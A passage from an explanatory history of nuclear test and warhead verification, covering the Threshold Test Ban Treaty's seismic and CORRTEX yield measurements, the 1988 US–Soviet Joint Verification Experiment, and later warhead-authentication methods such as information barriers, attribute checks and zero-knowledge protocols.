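The Air Force Technical Applications Center, which runs the American network for monitoring nuclear tests, began reporting Soviet yields well above the 150-kiloton limit soon after it took effect. The Carter administration complained privately, and the Soviet government rejected the charge. In 1977 the center's scientific panel agreed unanimously that the formula needed a bias correction, but recommended only about half the correction that the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating a Soviet test.

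That caution made some legal tests look like violations. With half the correction in the example above, the 100-kiloton test would still look like 167 kilotons, and any test above about 90 kilotons would appear to exceed the limit.

Over the next decade, other government panels recommended larger corrections, and the government raised its figure several times. It still repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations between 1981 and 1990. The Soviets had suspicions too. Timerbaev kept a 1985 document that records 13 American inquiries about Soviet tests and 8 Soviet inquiries about American ones.

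Critics of the treaty did not accept that a better correction would solve the problem. *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, called any correction "at best an educated guess". It argued that tests in the same area share the same bias, so analysts could still compare them. The largest explosions in Kazakhstan became noticeably bigger about two years after the treaty was signed. If the earlier ones had been at the limit, the later ones must have been above it. The paper argued that this pattern strongly suggested cheating.

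But nobody outside the Soviet Union knew that the earlier tests had been at the limit. The Office of Technology Assessment mentions another possible explanation, that the Soviets had moved their larger tests to Kazakhstan from the Arctic island of Novaya Zemlya. It also published estimates by the seismologist Lynn Sykes and colleagues for the six largest explosions in Kazakhstan between 1976 and 1986. With a correction of 0.35, the estimates averaged 153 kilotons from P-waves alone, and 150 when the team added surface waves where it could measure them. The highest estimate was 176 kilotons from P-waves alone, or 161 with surface waves included.

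Random error can put some estimates above 150 kilotons even when a country keeps to the limit. If it tests right at the limit, about half the estimates will exceed it. The Office of Technology Assessment found that about as many American tests as Soviet ones appeared to exceed the limit when analysts used the same method on both. Livermore also concluded from its own statistical studies that the Soviets were observing a limit consistent with 150 kilotons, and the head of its verification programme told the Senate so in February 1987. This is fairly strong evidence against a pattern of large violations, though it can't exclude an occasional small one.

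The 1974 treaty's original protocol addressed this problem by requiring each side to give the other the yields and locations of two past tests for each geologically distinct area, so that seismologists could calibrate their formulas. But the exchange was due only at ratification, and the US Senate would not ratify the treaty while senators doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields accurately enough. The two countries didn't exchange the data until June 1988.

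### How CORRTEX works

The Reagan administration wanted to measure yields at the test site instead. Its preferred method, CORRTEX (Continuous Reflectometry for Radius versus Time Experiments), estimates the yield from the speed of the shock wave in the rock close to the explosion. Los Alamos began developing the system in 1975 and refined it on hundreds of nuclear tests and chemical explosions, according to *Explosive Performance Measurements on Large, Multiple-Hole Arrays* (McKown, Eilers and Williams, 1995).

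The measurement goes as follows:

1. **Drilling.** A crew drills a "satellite hole" parallel to the hole that holds the nuclear device. For a yield near 150 kilotons, the two holes are about ten metres apart. The crew lowers a coaxial cable to below the depth of the device and fills in the hole.
2. **Pulses.** A recorder on the surface sends electrical pulses down the cable. Each pulse reflects from the far end and returns, and the round-trip time gives the length of the cable.
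3. **Crushing.** The explosion's electromagnetic pulse marks time zero. When the shock wave reaches the cable, it crushes it and causes a short circuit. Pulses now reflect from the crushed point, which moves up the cable as the shock wave expands, so they return sooner and sooner.
4. **The curve.** Analysts know the distance between the two holes and the depth of the crushed point. From these they calculate the radius of the shock wave at each moment.
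5. **The fit.** They find the yield whose predicted curve best matches the measured one.

For the last step Los Alamos used an empirical formula. One published version is:

R = 6.29 × Y^(1/3) × (t / Y^(1/3))^0.475

R is the radius of the shock wave in metres, t is the time in milliseconds, and Y is again the yield in kilotons. One millisecond after the explosion, the formula gives a radius of 15.1 metres for 150 kilotons and 17.1 metres for 300 kilotons. Doubling the yield adds only two metres to the radius, so a small error in measuring distance causes a large error in the estimated yield. The Office of Technology Assessment estimated that an error of one metre would change the result by about 50 kilotons.

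The crew therefore has to survey the holes precisely, even though they may be 700 metres deep. The crew also needs to know how fast signals travel through the cable. McKown and colleagues warn that this speed can vary with temperature and from reel to reel, and that a variation of 0.5 percent can cause significant errors. Over 700 metres, 0.5 percent is 3.5 metres. They solved this by putting loops of known length into the cable at measured positions. Each loop shows up as a step in the data, and the crew can calculate the true speed from the size of the step.

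The formula also works only for a short time. At first, the design of the device and its container affects the shock wave, and later the type of rock matters more. Between these two stages, the shock wave's radius is nearly the same in most of the rocks where the Americans had tested. For a 150-kiloton explosion, this period lasts from about 0.5 to 2.6 milliseconds, while the radius grows from 11 to 24 metres. Scientists had found this period by experience and did not fully understand the physics behind it.

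Outside those conditions the results could be poor. For one low-yield explosion in alluvium, a loose sediment, the formula gave between 30 and 82 percent of the true yield. For Piledriver, a 62-kiloton test in granite, analysts got an average of 110 kilotons with a wide time window and 60 with a narrower one. They knew which window to choose from previous tests in similar rock. Like seismology, CORRTEX inferred the yield from the movement of rock, so it was no more "direct" in that respect.

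### Which method was more accurate?

Scientists expressed the accuracy of each method as an uncertainty factor. With a factor of 2, about 95 percent of the estimates for a 150-kiloton test should fall between 75 and 300 kilotons, and more than half should fall between 118 and 190.

American officials usually gave an uncertainty factor of 2 for seismic methods, but that figure assumed that analysts used only P-waves. Adding surface waves and Lg waves, which travel through the Earth's crust, reduces the uncertainty because the errors in these measurements are largely independent and partly cancel out. Combining three independent methods that each have a factor of 2 gives a factor of 2^(1/√3), or about 1.5. In Nevada, the best single measurement had a factor of 1.45, and a weighted average of three reduced this to 1.33.

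The bias shifts every P-wave estimate in the same direction, so averaging can't remove it. Removing it requires calibration with explosions of known yield. The table gives the Office of Technology Assessment's estimates for large Soviet tests and its general figure for radiochemical analysis.

| Method | Uncertainty factor | What the testing country has to provide |
|---|---|---|
| P-waves at distant stations | 2 | Nothing |
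| Several kinds of seismic wave combined | 1.5 to 1.6 | Nothing |
| The same combination, calibrated | 1.3 | Tests of known yield in each distinct area |
| CORRTEX | 1.3 | A hole beside the device, rock data and weeks of access |
| Radiochemical analysis of the debris | 1.1 | Access to the site and possibly secret design information |

CORRTEX and calibrated seismology thus had the same stated accuracy, but both figures were predictions of how the methods would perform on Soviet territory. The CORRTEX figure applied only above 50 kilotons and in familiar kinds of rock, and van der Vink and Paine note that it was based on four experiments with satellite holes, all in Nevada. The seismic figure depended on a calibration that had not yet taken place.

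CORRTEX required much more of the testing country. Foreign staff would be at the site for about ten weeks before each test. They would need to examine the outside of the container, since a long or oddly shaped one could distort the shock wave. Their cables could also pick up the electromagnetic pulse, which contains information about the weapon's design, so Los Alamos designed the recorder to avoid measuring it. CORRTEX also could not be used on a secret test, because someone has to drill the hole in advance.

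The Office of Technology Assessment thought the parties could use CORRTEX on a few explosions to calibrate the seismic stations, then stop using it. The Reagan administration instead wanted to use it routinely, and a White House statement (Reagan Library, 1988) called it "the most accurate technique available". Critics, including van der Vink and Paine, accused officials of exaggerating the uncertainty in seismic measurements to protect nuclear testing.

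### The Joint Verification Experiment

Scientists from the two countries met in Geneva in July 1986 to exchange data on their preferred methods. The Soviets favoured seismic monitoring and objected to foreign inspectors at their test site unless the Americans could show that the inspectors would learn no unnecessary secrets. In 1987 senior specialists from the weapons laboratories joined the diplomats there, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

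The American head of the working group on site visits told an oral history project at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, that in 1987 the group was only discussing how the two sides could visit each other's test sites. Those talks, under the chief American negotiator, C. Paul Robinson, produced the idea of measuring an explosion together at each site. The two governments agreed to the joint measurements at the Washington summit that December.

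Both visits took place in January 1988. The captions in the James Martin Center's *JVE at Nevada Test Site* record a Soviet flag flying over the Nevada Test Site and a tour of a Los Alamos CORRTEX trailer on 27 January. Workers also bundled cables to show the visitors how it was done, although there was no actual test.

The Americans then had to take their equipment to Kazakhstan. In April a US Air Force C-5 transport aircraft carried parts of a drill rig that weighed 110,000 pounds. The two foreign ministers signed the formal agreement in Moscow on 30 May, when Soviet technicians were already at work in Nevada. In July the Air Force loaded another 130,000 pounds of CORRTEX equipment. The James Martin Center's *30 Years Since a Historic Breakthrough* recounts that when one of these huge aircraft landed near Semipalatinsk, a local resident reportedly asked, "Is this war?"

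Shortly before the first explosion, the Los Angeles Times article *Nevada A-Blast Set--and Soviet Scientists Have Front-Row Seat* reported that the 45 Soviet staff lived in Mercury, a government settlement in the desert, and commuted 35 miles to the shaft. Orange plastic fencing surrounded their trailers, and Americans needed an invitation to enter. Signs along the fenced cables between the Soviet equipment and the device warned that guards could use deadly force. The United States exploded six other nuclear devices during the visit, and each time it confined the Soviet staff to Mercury.

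On 28 June the two sides exchanged rock cores and data on five past tests each, including yields. Troy Wade, the acting head of American nuclear weapons programmes, said the Americans had never seen Soviet yields before. Seismologists could now calibrate their yield estimates against the exchanged data.

On 17 July Soviet inspectors searched the crates of three departing Americans and found tools, wire, and samples of soil and rock from the test site. The State Department called it a misunderstanding but said the three would not return. In *Interview with Troy Wade* (2004), recorded for UNLV's Nevada Test Site Oral History Project, Wade said that political concerns, technical difficulties and cultural differences had made the experience very intense. Charles McWilliam, the lead American negotiator at Semipalatinsk, said in the same project's *Interview with Charles McWilliam* (2004) that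 the drill rig eventually went home through Vladivostok, on the Pacific coast.

The Americans exploded the first device, Kearsarge, 2,020 feet below the Nevada desert on 17 August 1988. It cost $25 million, an ordinary price for an American test, and its only purpose was to try out the measuring equipment. The second explosion, Shagan, followed at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. At each site both teams measured the explosion from close to the device, and each country also recorded both explosions seismically. Scientists from the private American–Soviet seismic project set up their own instruments in California and Nevada to record Kearsarge.

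### An awkward result in Nevada

Kearsarge had a planned yield of 140 kilotons. The Washington Post reported that CORRTEX had measured about 155 to 163 kilotons, which would put the American demonstration over the legal limit. The two measurements probably came from separate cables, one in the satellite hole and one in the hole with the device. TASS, the Soviet news agency, reported that Soviet seismic equipment had measured exactly the planned 140 kilotons, and noted the irony. Robinson insisted that the yield was clearly below the limit.

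The CORRTEX readings were 11 to 16 percent above the planned yield, well within the promised 30 percent. The Soviet reading matched the planned yield exactly, but this proves little because it was a single reading by the side that wanted to promote seismology.

Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, put the yield much higher, at 180 kilotons, in a 2005 newspaper interview that Timerbaev cites. He said the ground had collapsed as a result. Timerbaev adds that the Americans were upset and asked the Soviets not to discuss it publicly. The collapse doesn't show that the yield was over the limit, because craters often form over underground tests within it. The CORRTEX readings can't show which figure is right either, because they are within a factor of 1.3 of both 140 and 180 kilotons.

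Outsiders had little chance to check because the US government refused to release the yield of the Soviet explosion or the data on the five earlier Soviet tests. According to van der Vink and Paine, the Soviets had given permission to publish both, but Robinson's side of the talks maintained that the two governments had never agreed on this.

Better evidence came in 1989, when the Soviet journal *Atomnaya Energiya* published the yields of many past explosions at Semipalatinsk in an article that Mikhailov co-wrote. A station in Norway had recorded Lg waves from four of the more recent explosions, and the yields estimated from those waves were all within a factor of 1.3 of the published ones. The sample was small, but the estimates were this close even though the station was far away and the signals were weak. The study that supplied the Shagan River constants for the worked example reached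 a similar result with P-waves. Adding the newly published yields hardly changed its formula, so seismologists had estimated the bias quite well from outside the Soviet Union.

For the Soviet participants, the main achievement was the contact with American scientists. Mikhailov valued talking to American nuclear physicists more than the monitoring procedures. Evgeny Avrorin, the scientific director of Chelyabinsk-70, recalled an American at Semipalatinsk who had imagined Soviet people quite differently and now could not see how the two countries could start a war. These recollections may be rosy, since people tend to remember warmly a joint project they worked hard on, but the contacts did lead to further cooperation between the laboratories.

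### The 1990 protocol

The negotiators did not choose between the two methods. The new protocol, which the two countries signed on 1 June 1990, allowed both. Under the *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), as it stood with this protocol, the verifying country's rights depended on the planned yield:

| Planned yield of the test | What the other country could do |
|---|---|
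| 35 kilotons or less | Monitor with national technical means |
| Above 35 and up to 50 kilotons | Also inspect the site and check the rock and test conditions |
| Above 50 kilotons | Also measure the yield with CORRTEX or a similar method, at agreed seismic stations in the testing country, or both; inspect the site if it did not use the CORRTEX-type method |

These rights would have meant little if a country conducted only small tests, so the protocol guaranteed access for CORRTEX-type measurements even if no test exceeded 50 kilotons. The minimum was two tests a year for the first five years and one a year after that. The measurements could improve the seismic formulas, much as the Office of Technology Assessment had suggested.

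The testing country had to give at least 200 days' notice, and the other country then had 20 days to say what it wanted to measure. If the verifying country chose the CORRTEX-type method, the testing country had to describe the rock, the water table and the container at least 120 days before the test. It also had to disclose any known hole larger than a cubic metre in the measurement zone. The two sides had to agree in advance on how to verify any test above 35 kilotons in a cavity larger than 20,000 cubic metres, which might muffle the seismic signal.

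If a test had an unusual layout that would distort the shock wave, the verifying country could demand a separate "reference test" with a standard layout, measure it on site, and compare the seismic signals from the two tests. The testing country kept control of the explosion throughout and didn't have to wait if the visitors' equipment broke down.

The treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990, more than 16 years after Nixon and Brezhnev signed it. The Soviet Union had conducted its last nuclear test on 24 October, so the Americans never used CORRTEX on a Soviet test under the treaty.

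## How can an inspector confirm that a warhead is real without learning its design?

To confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead, an inspector must measure the warhead itself, usually through its radiation, whereas a team measuring the yield of a test can stay several metres from the device and ignore what is inside it. Each isotope of uranium and plutonium emits gamma rays at characteristic energies. A good detector sorts the rays by energy into a spectrum, a graph whose peaks show which isotopes are present.

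The spectrum can also reveal some information about the design. Gamma rays pass through other materials in the warhead on their way to the detector, and these materials absorb some energies more than others. The relative heights of the peaks therefore depend partly on the type and thickness of those materials.

### Counting warheads through a canister

Inspectors under the INF Treaty avoided this problem by measuring something much cruder. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20, a missile with three warheads, but allowed the SS-25, a longer-range missile with one. The Soviet Union planned to station SS-25s at former SS-20 bases, and American negotiators worried that a sealed SS-25 canister might conceal an SS-20. The two governments agreed that inspectors could measure the fast neutrons from a canister, because three warheads produce a different pattern from one.

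The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment* describes the procedure. In the summer of 1989 an American team measured radiation at an SS-20 base and an SS-25 base, and Soviet escorts confirmed the readings, which became the benchmark for later visits. If a canister's reading was within 50 percent of the benchmark, the inspectors accepted that the missile inside was not banned. Otherwise the Soviets had to open the canister. The inspectors could also choose one canister at random for the Soviets to open, whatever the readings showed.

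The wide margin was good enough because the missiles were very different. To use invented numbers, if an SS-25 gives a reading of 100 neutrons a minute and three warheads give about 300, a limit of 150 leaves plenty of room for error. A neutron count also reveals far less about a warhead than a gamma-ray spectrum does. According to *Radiation detection in treaty verification*, a Sandia paper, the neutron count was the only check in the treaty that dealt with the nuclear parts of the missiles.

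DeLand writes that inspectors used the equipment again for START and New START, for almost 30 years in all. An agreement reached in START's Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission lists two neutron detectors of "Sandia National Laboratory design". Sandia later built replacements for New START, and *New radiation detectors developed at Sandia used for New START inspections* (2018) describes their purpose as confirming that objects were not nuclear.

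All of these checks were designed to catch a country hiding a warhead. Under a treaty that required countries to dismantle warheads, a country might instead be tempted to hand over a fake and keep the real warhead. If the fake gave off convincing radiation, a simple neutron count would not expose it.

### The Black Sea experiment

In 1989 a group of physicists had a rare chance to see how much an outsider can learn from a real warhead. Sea-launched cruise missiles had become an obstacle in the START negotiations because they are small, and the nuclear and conventional versions often look identical. The American and Soviet governments had agreed in December 1987 to experiment with ways of verifying limits on them, but had not done so. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), the private group behind the seismic stations in Kazakhstan, arranged an experiment with the Soviet Academy of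 Sciences instead.

The Soviet Navy provided the cruiser Slava, which lay at anchor off Yalta on 5 July with a single nuclear-armed missile on board. Cochran (2011) recalls in *The Black Sea Experiment* that he led an American team of five, none of them from a weapons laboratory. More than two dozen Soviet scientists took part, including a group from the Kurchatov Institute, a nuclear research centre in Moscow.

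The people responsible for nuclear weapons were less keen. The US Navy feared that Soviet inspectors would ask to board its ships in return. Yuli Khariton, who headed the weapons laboratory Arzamas-16, later told the physicist Frank von Hippel that he had objected strongly and that Gorbachev had overruled him.

The two teams tried seven kinds of detector:

| Detector | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|
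| American germanium gamma-ray detector | On the launch tube, about 70 cm from the centre of the warhead | Identified uranium-235 and plutonium-239 |
| Three other portable gamma-ray detectors, two Soviet and one American | Portable | Less precise, and added nothing to the germanium results |
| Large Soviet gamma-ray detector in a truck | On the deck of a ship alongside | Detected the Slava, but not the warhead |
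| Soviet gamma-ray "telescope" in a truck | On shore | Missed the warhead; Soviet scientists said it had found it from 12 metres away in port a few days earlier |
| Soviet neutron detectors in two helicopters | About 30 and 76 metres from the ship | Located the warhead in the correct part of the ship |

These distances roughly matched the theory. Soviet scientists had disagreed beforehand about whether anyone could detect a warhead from kilometres away. In *Detecting nuclear warheads*, a joint American–Soviet group (Fetter, Frolov and colleagues, 1990) calculated that an ordinary warhead without shielding could be detected from tens of metres away at most.

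The helicopters performed best at long range, but at 76 metres the signal was barely above the detection threshold. *The Black Sea Experiment* (Belyaev, Lebedev and colleagues, 1990) describes how the Soviet team divided the ship into ten zones and looked for neutron counts well above the background. From 30 metres, the zone with the missile gave 6.9 counts a second above background, against a threshold of 2.5. From 76 metres, it gave 2.9 against a threshold of 2.7. At the closer distance, a zone at one end of the ship also reached its threshold, and the team marked it "maybe", although the only warhead was elsewhere. The team had experience with this equipment, because the Soviet Navy had used it to look for nuclear weapons on American warships in the Mediterranean in 1978 and 1979.

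The American detector had to be much closer but could identify the material it detected. The Soviets allowed ten minutes of measurement, and a KGB officer stood by to enforce the limit. Cochran and his colleague Steve Fetter collected 24 minutes of data by adding periods for setup and calibration. *Gamma-Ray Measurements of a Soviet Cruise-Missile Warhead* (Fetter, Cochran and colleagues, 1990) reports 393 counts a second on the loaded launch tube, 36 on the empty one next to it and 11 on the deck. The team estimated that they could have identified the uranium and plutonium from about four metres away.

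The scientists who measured the warhead's spectrum did not think they had learned any secrets, because many different designs could have produced the same spectrum. They concluded that measurements at a few points, lasting less than an hour, would not reveal sensitive design information. The Russian weapons laboratories disagreed. According to Cochran, scientists at Livermore then started from a library of American warhead designs and looked for the ones that best fitted the published spectrum. He heard that they had reached a conclusion about the warhead's general type, though he didn't think it could harm Soviet security.

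How much a spectrum reveals depends on what its reader already knows, which the host cannot find out. The Americans also found traces of uranium-232, which forms in reactors, and inferred that the Soviet Union had made some of its weapons uranium from used reactor fuel. An inspector would not need to know this to confirm that a warhead is real.

The experiment didn't lead to a verified agreement. In December 1989 General Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, rejected Cochran's proposal to store naval warheads on shore, partly because there was no effective way to verify it. Less than two years later, Presidents Bush and Gorbachev each pledged to remove tactical nuclear weapons from surface ships, without any verification.

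### Comparing a warhead with a template

The INF benchmark was a rough example of the template method. Both sides first agree that a particular warhead is genuine. A device records that warhead's radiation as a template, and inspectors use the device to compare later warheads of the same type with the template.

Sandia built the best-known device of this kind, the Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS), between 1999 and 2001. It was based on equipment that Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles and dismantles American warheads, had used since 1994 to confirm which plutonium cores were in which containers. The United States therefore had a use for the method before it was needed for any treaty.

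*Trusted Radiation Identification System* (Seager, Mitchell and colleagues, 2001) describes how the system compares an item with a template. A sodium iodide crystal detects the item's gamma rays, with much less precision than germanium would. The processor subtracts the background and sorts the rays into 17 energy groups. For each group, it divides the difference between the item and the template by the expected uncertainty and squares the result. The score is roughly the average of the 17 squares, and the item matches if its score is below 4. A difference of 1.5 times the uncertainty in every group would give a score of about 2.25, which passes, and a difference of 3 times the uncertainty would give about 9, which fails.

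Trials at Pantex suggested that this is enough to recognise a type of warhead. Tewell (2014), in *Template Measurement Approach*, reports that different types were clearly distinguishable but that individual warheads were very difficult to identify. Identifying the type would be enough for most treaties.

The method works less well on warheads that rely on uranium-235, because other materials easily absorb its low-energy gamma rays. Oak Ridge, another American government laboratory, developed a system that can send neutrons into the object and measure the response. It correctly distinguished 16 types of weapons and components in a blind test. But Yan and Glaser note in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* that Oak Ridge had apparently never combined the system with an information barrier.

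The biggest weakness of the template method is the reference warhead. If the host supplies a fake one, genuine warheads will fail the comparison and identical fakes will pass. Yan and Glaser suggest that inspectors pick the reference at random from warheads deployed on missiles. To be fairly sure of fooling them, a country would have to put fakes on a large share of the missiles it relies on to deter an attack. This seems a reasonable safeguard, but it depends on an assumption about military behaviour that no instrument can test.

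The template is also secret, so the host won't let the inspector take it home. But the inspector won't trust the host to store it for years without altering it.

### Inside an information barrier

Under the INF and START treaties, inspectors brought their own radiation detectors. Seager and colleagues argue that protecting a warhead's design requires the host to supply the equipment instead, which makes it much harder to convince the inspector that the result is genuine.

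The processor has two separate computers, which the designers call the red side and the black side. The red side receives the gamma-ray data and compares them with the template. The black side connects to a small keypad and a four-line screen. A steel plate between the two computers blocks radio signals, and the computers communicate by light through pinholes in the plate.

Once the measurement starts, the two sides exchange only whole numbers. If the red side sends a 7 (an invented number), the black side might look up message 7 and display "template confirmed". The red side cannot send a spectrum this way. The design allows three exceptions, all for checking software or keys before the red side handles anything secret.

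Both computers sit inside a welded stainless steel case that keeps radio signals in and shows signs of tampering. The metal in each weld forms a random crystal pattern, and a hand-held scanner can use this pattern to identify the case in about ten minutes. The scanner also reveals holes that are hard to see. Circuit boards at the ends of the case carry long, closely spaced wires, so drilling through a board is likely to break a wire.

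The inspector can check the software without reading it. The inspector types in a number, and each computer calculates a code from that number and its own software. An identical machine with trusted software has already produced a code from the same number. If a computer's code differs from the trusted machine's code, somebody has changed the software.

A similar method protects the template. The host and the inspector each supply a random number, and the red side combines the two to create a private key and signs the template with it. Any later change can then be detected, as with the data from Sandia's seismic stations. The private key disappears when the machine is switched off. The inspector can keep the matching public key, which is enough to check the signature but not to forge one.

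These protections only work on the parts of the system they cover. Weber, Strother and colleagues point out in *Next Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (NG-TRIS)* that the first TRIS left the device that digitised the detector's signals outside the sealed case. The software check also did not cover the data on an internal chip. Sandia fixed such problems in a new version, but the original had these gaps even though the specialists who built it had tried hard to leave none.

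Nearly two decades after the first TRIS, Glaser, Barak and colleagues wrote in *Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (2020) that nobody had successfully authenticated an information barrier. The United States had once certified one for use on a classified object with Russian visitors present, but the visitors had no way to check the machine themselves.

They proposed making the barrier simpler. Their prototype uses a processor design from the 1970s and stores the template as holes in a punched card. Before the first inspection, the machine calculates a code from the card, and the inspector keeps the code to confirm later that the host is using the same card. If the two governments become more willing to share information, they can cover the card with a mask that exposes only a few agreed holes. In a test at a Nevada facility, the prototype accepted the same plutonium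 ball in all 100 measurements. The test shows that the prototype gives consistent results on a genuine item, but not that it would catch a clever fake.

### Checking agreed attributes

In the attribute method, the two sides agree on properties that a real warhead should have, and the machine shows whether the item has them. This method needs no reference warhead. Yan and Glaser write that most research moved to it in the 1990s because governments had not resolved their concerns about keeping templates secret.

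In 1999 Sandia tested an early attribute device, the Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System, at Pantex. The device used a single germanium detector to check for weapon-grade plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Seager (2007), in *Trusted Radiation Attribute Demonstration System (TRADS) and Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS)*, writes that Sandia built it with START III in mind, a treaty the United States and Russia never concluded.

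A Russian device from the same period, AVNG, made three checks:

- the item contains plutonium
- it contains more than 2 kilograms of plutonium
- the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1, as in plutonium made for weapons

The system used a gamma-ray detector to identify which isotopes were present and in what ratio. A neutron counter then measured the amount of plutonium, much as inspectors do with civilian material. Plutonium-240 atoms sometimes split on their own, and each split can release several neutrons at almost the same instant. The rate at which neutrons arrive together therefore indicates how much plutonium-240 there is.

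Suppose the neutron counter finds 180 grams of plutonium-240 and the gamma-ray detector finds a ratio of 0.06. Then:

plutonium-239 = 180 / 0.06 = 3,000 grams

With the plutonium-240 included, the item contains about 3.2 kilograms. It passes all three checks, and the inspector sees only three yes answers and never the figures. (These quantities are invented.)

In this example, the host could remove a kilogram of plutonium beforehand and the item would still pass. Once the parties have agreed on a threshold, the host knows exactly how much cheating the machine will miss, as Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*. A lump of weapons plutonium that had never been in a warhead would also pass. The inspector can't tell which type of warhead is in the container. A warhead without plutonium would fail all three checks.

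Göttsche and Kirchner (2014), in *Measurement Techniques for Warhead Authentication with Attributes*, examine a further problem. The inspector doesn't fully know how the materials in the object are arranged, and the arrangement affects how much radiation gets out, so the same reading can have more than one explanation.

Checking more attributes makes a fake harder to build. In August 2000, American laboratories showed a Russian delegation at Los Alamos a device that checked six. Besides the three that AVNG checked, it tested the plutonium's age, whether the plutonium was free of oxide, and whether the object was symmetrical. China's weapons laboratories completed a similar device in 2011. But the parties have to agree on every attribute and threshold, and each side may worry that another test would reveal more about its designs.

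### The Trilateral Initiative

AVNG came out of the Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the IAEA ran from 1996 to 2002. They wanted IAEA inspectors to verify plutonium that the two countries no longer needed for weapons, including plutonium in forms that were still secret. The IAEA employs people from many countries without nuclear weapons, so a leak could help another country build a bomb.

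Scientists at VNIIEF, the former Arzamas-16, designed and developed AVNG with support from Los Alamos and Livermore. The Russian design presumably made the machine easier for Russia to certify, but the Americans and the IAEA then had to satisfy themselves that its results could be trusted.

They had not finished when the initiative ended in 2002. The two governments let the work continue under the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange, a US–Russian agreement that allowed the laboratories to share sensitive but unclassified technical information. Pregenzer and Dreicer say that agreement ran from 1994 to 2005.

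Yan and Glaser date the demonstration of AVNG to June 2009, in VNIIEF's home city of Sarov. The scientists tested it on samples containing several kilograms of plutonium. They ran it both in the secure mode that an inspection would use and in an open mode that lets visitors see the measurements. Mayhew (2021), in *Back to the Future*, says that in 2010 the scientists demonstrated a prototype that would satisfy security officials in both countries. He cites a Los Alamos report from July of that year, which may explain the difference in dates. In either case, the machine was ready at least seven years after the initiative it was built for had ended.

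Mayhew argues that verification equipment often takes longer to develop and authenticate than political interest in it lasts. The initiative's dates are consistent with this argument, but faster laboratory work might not have saved the initiative. Mayhew and colleagues write that political momentum had faded and that the parties had not agreed on what would count as permanently removing material from weapons use. The work had also covered only plutonium.

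Russia also removed one reason for such a device. The governments had wanted to confirm that plutonium entering a storage site at Mayak, in the Urals, came from weapons. Russia eventually decided to store only plutonium that it had converted into unclassified forms. Inspectors could then measure the plutonium without an information barrier, but they could no longer tell whether it had ever been in a warhead.

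Britain and Norway later studied how a country without nuclear weapons could take part in such inspections. To avoid handling secrets, they practised on a mock bomb called Odin, which contained radioactive cobalt and sodium instead of plutonium.

### Zero-knowledge verification

An information barrier takes a secret measurement of the warhead and hides it from the inspector. Alexander Glaser of Princeton, the cryptographer Boaz Barak and the physicist Robert Goldston wondered whether an inspector could do without the secret measurement. They borrowed the zero-knowledge proof, a method from computer science for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

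Their 2012 paper explains the idea with marbles. Alice has two bags and wants to prove to Bob that they hold the same number of marbles, without revealing the number. She prepares ten pairs of buckets. For each pair, she picks a large random number and puts that many marbles in both buckets. Bob chooses nine pairs and counts the marbles to check that the buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and Bob counts the totals. If the totals are equal, the bags held the same number of marbles, but Bob can't work out that number because he never learned how many marbles were already in the buckets.

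*A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014) applied this to warheads. The inspector shines a beam of neutrons through an object onto an array of detectors. Dense parts block more neutrons, so the counts would normally form a picture of the inside, like an X-ray. To prevent this, the host secretly gives each detector a starting count, chosen so that it and the expected count add up to a fixed total.

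Glaser (2015), in a talk at Los Alamos, used a maximum count of 5,000. The other numbers in this example are invented:

| Detector | Expected count from a real warhead | Starting count | Total for a real warhead | Count from a fake | Total for the fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,200 | 3,800 | 5,000 | 1,900 | 5,700 |
| B | 3,400 | 1,600 | 5,000 | 3,400 | 5,000 |
| C | 4,700 | 300 | 5,000 | 4,700 | 5,000 |

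With a real warhead, every detector shows 5,000, the same as it would with no starting count and nothing in the beam, so the totals don't reveal the picture. With the fake, detector A shows 5,700 because some material is missing and more neutrons get through. A count of 5,000 typically varies by about 70 at random, so an excess of 700 is unmistakable. The host also builds the usual random variation into the starting counts so that the scatter in the totals doesn't reveal the picture either.

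But the host could rig the starting counts. Setting detector A to 3,100 instead of 3,800 would bring the fake's total to 5,000. To prevent this, the host has to prepare two arrays, and the inspector randomly assigns one to the item under inspection and the other to a trusted reference warhead. If the host has rigged one array to suit the fake, the inspector has a 50 percent chance of using it on the reference warhead. Detector A would then show 3,100 + 1,200 = 4,300 instead of 5,000, exposing the cheating.

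The chance that a cheating host goes undetected halves with every round. After five rounds it is 1 in 32, or about 3 percent, which is consistent with the 95 percent confidence that Glaser gives for five rounds.

The early evidence came from computer simulations. In the 2012 version, the researchers could detect the removal of 800 grams of plutonium from a simplified model of a plutonium core, or the substitution of lead. A Princeton team then tested the idea physically in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), using detectors with tiny droplets that turn into bubbles when neutrons hit them. People can count the bubbles without electronics, so the detector has no software to rig. The team confirmed that it could compare objects without revealing their shape or composition, but it did not use warheads.

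Fast neutrons interact with different isotopes in similar ways, so a fake made of the right element but the wrong isotope might pass. A team at MIT developed a method that can tell isotopes apart and tested it in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017). Each isotope absorbs and re-emits photons at particular energies. In this method, high-energy photons pass through the object and hit a foil whose exact composition only the host knows. The inspector sees a signal that depends on both the object and the foil, so they can compare two objects without knowing what either contains.

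Both methods still need a genuine reference warhead, and the MIT team left open how to establish one. According to GlobalSpec, the Princeton method also prevents the inspector from examining the starting counts or the prepared detectors, because they contain the secret. The random swap makes rigging risky, but an inspector may still feel uneasy about a machine they aren't allowed to open. Researchers at Sandia tried to solve this with time-encoded imaging, which compares two objects directly, without secret starting counts.

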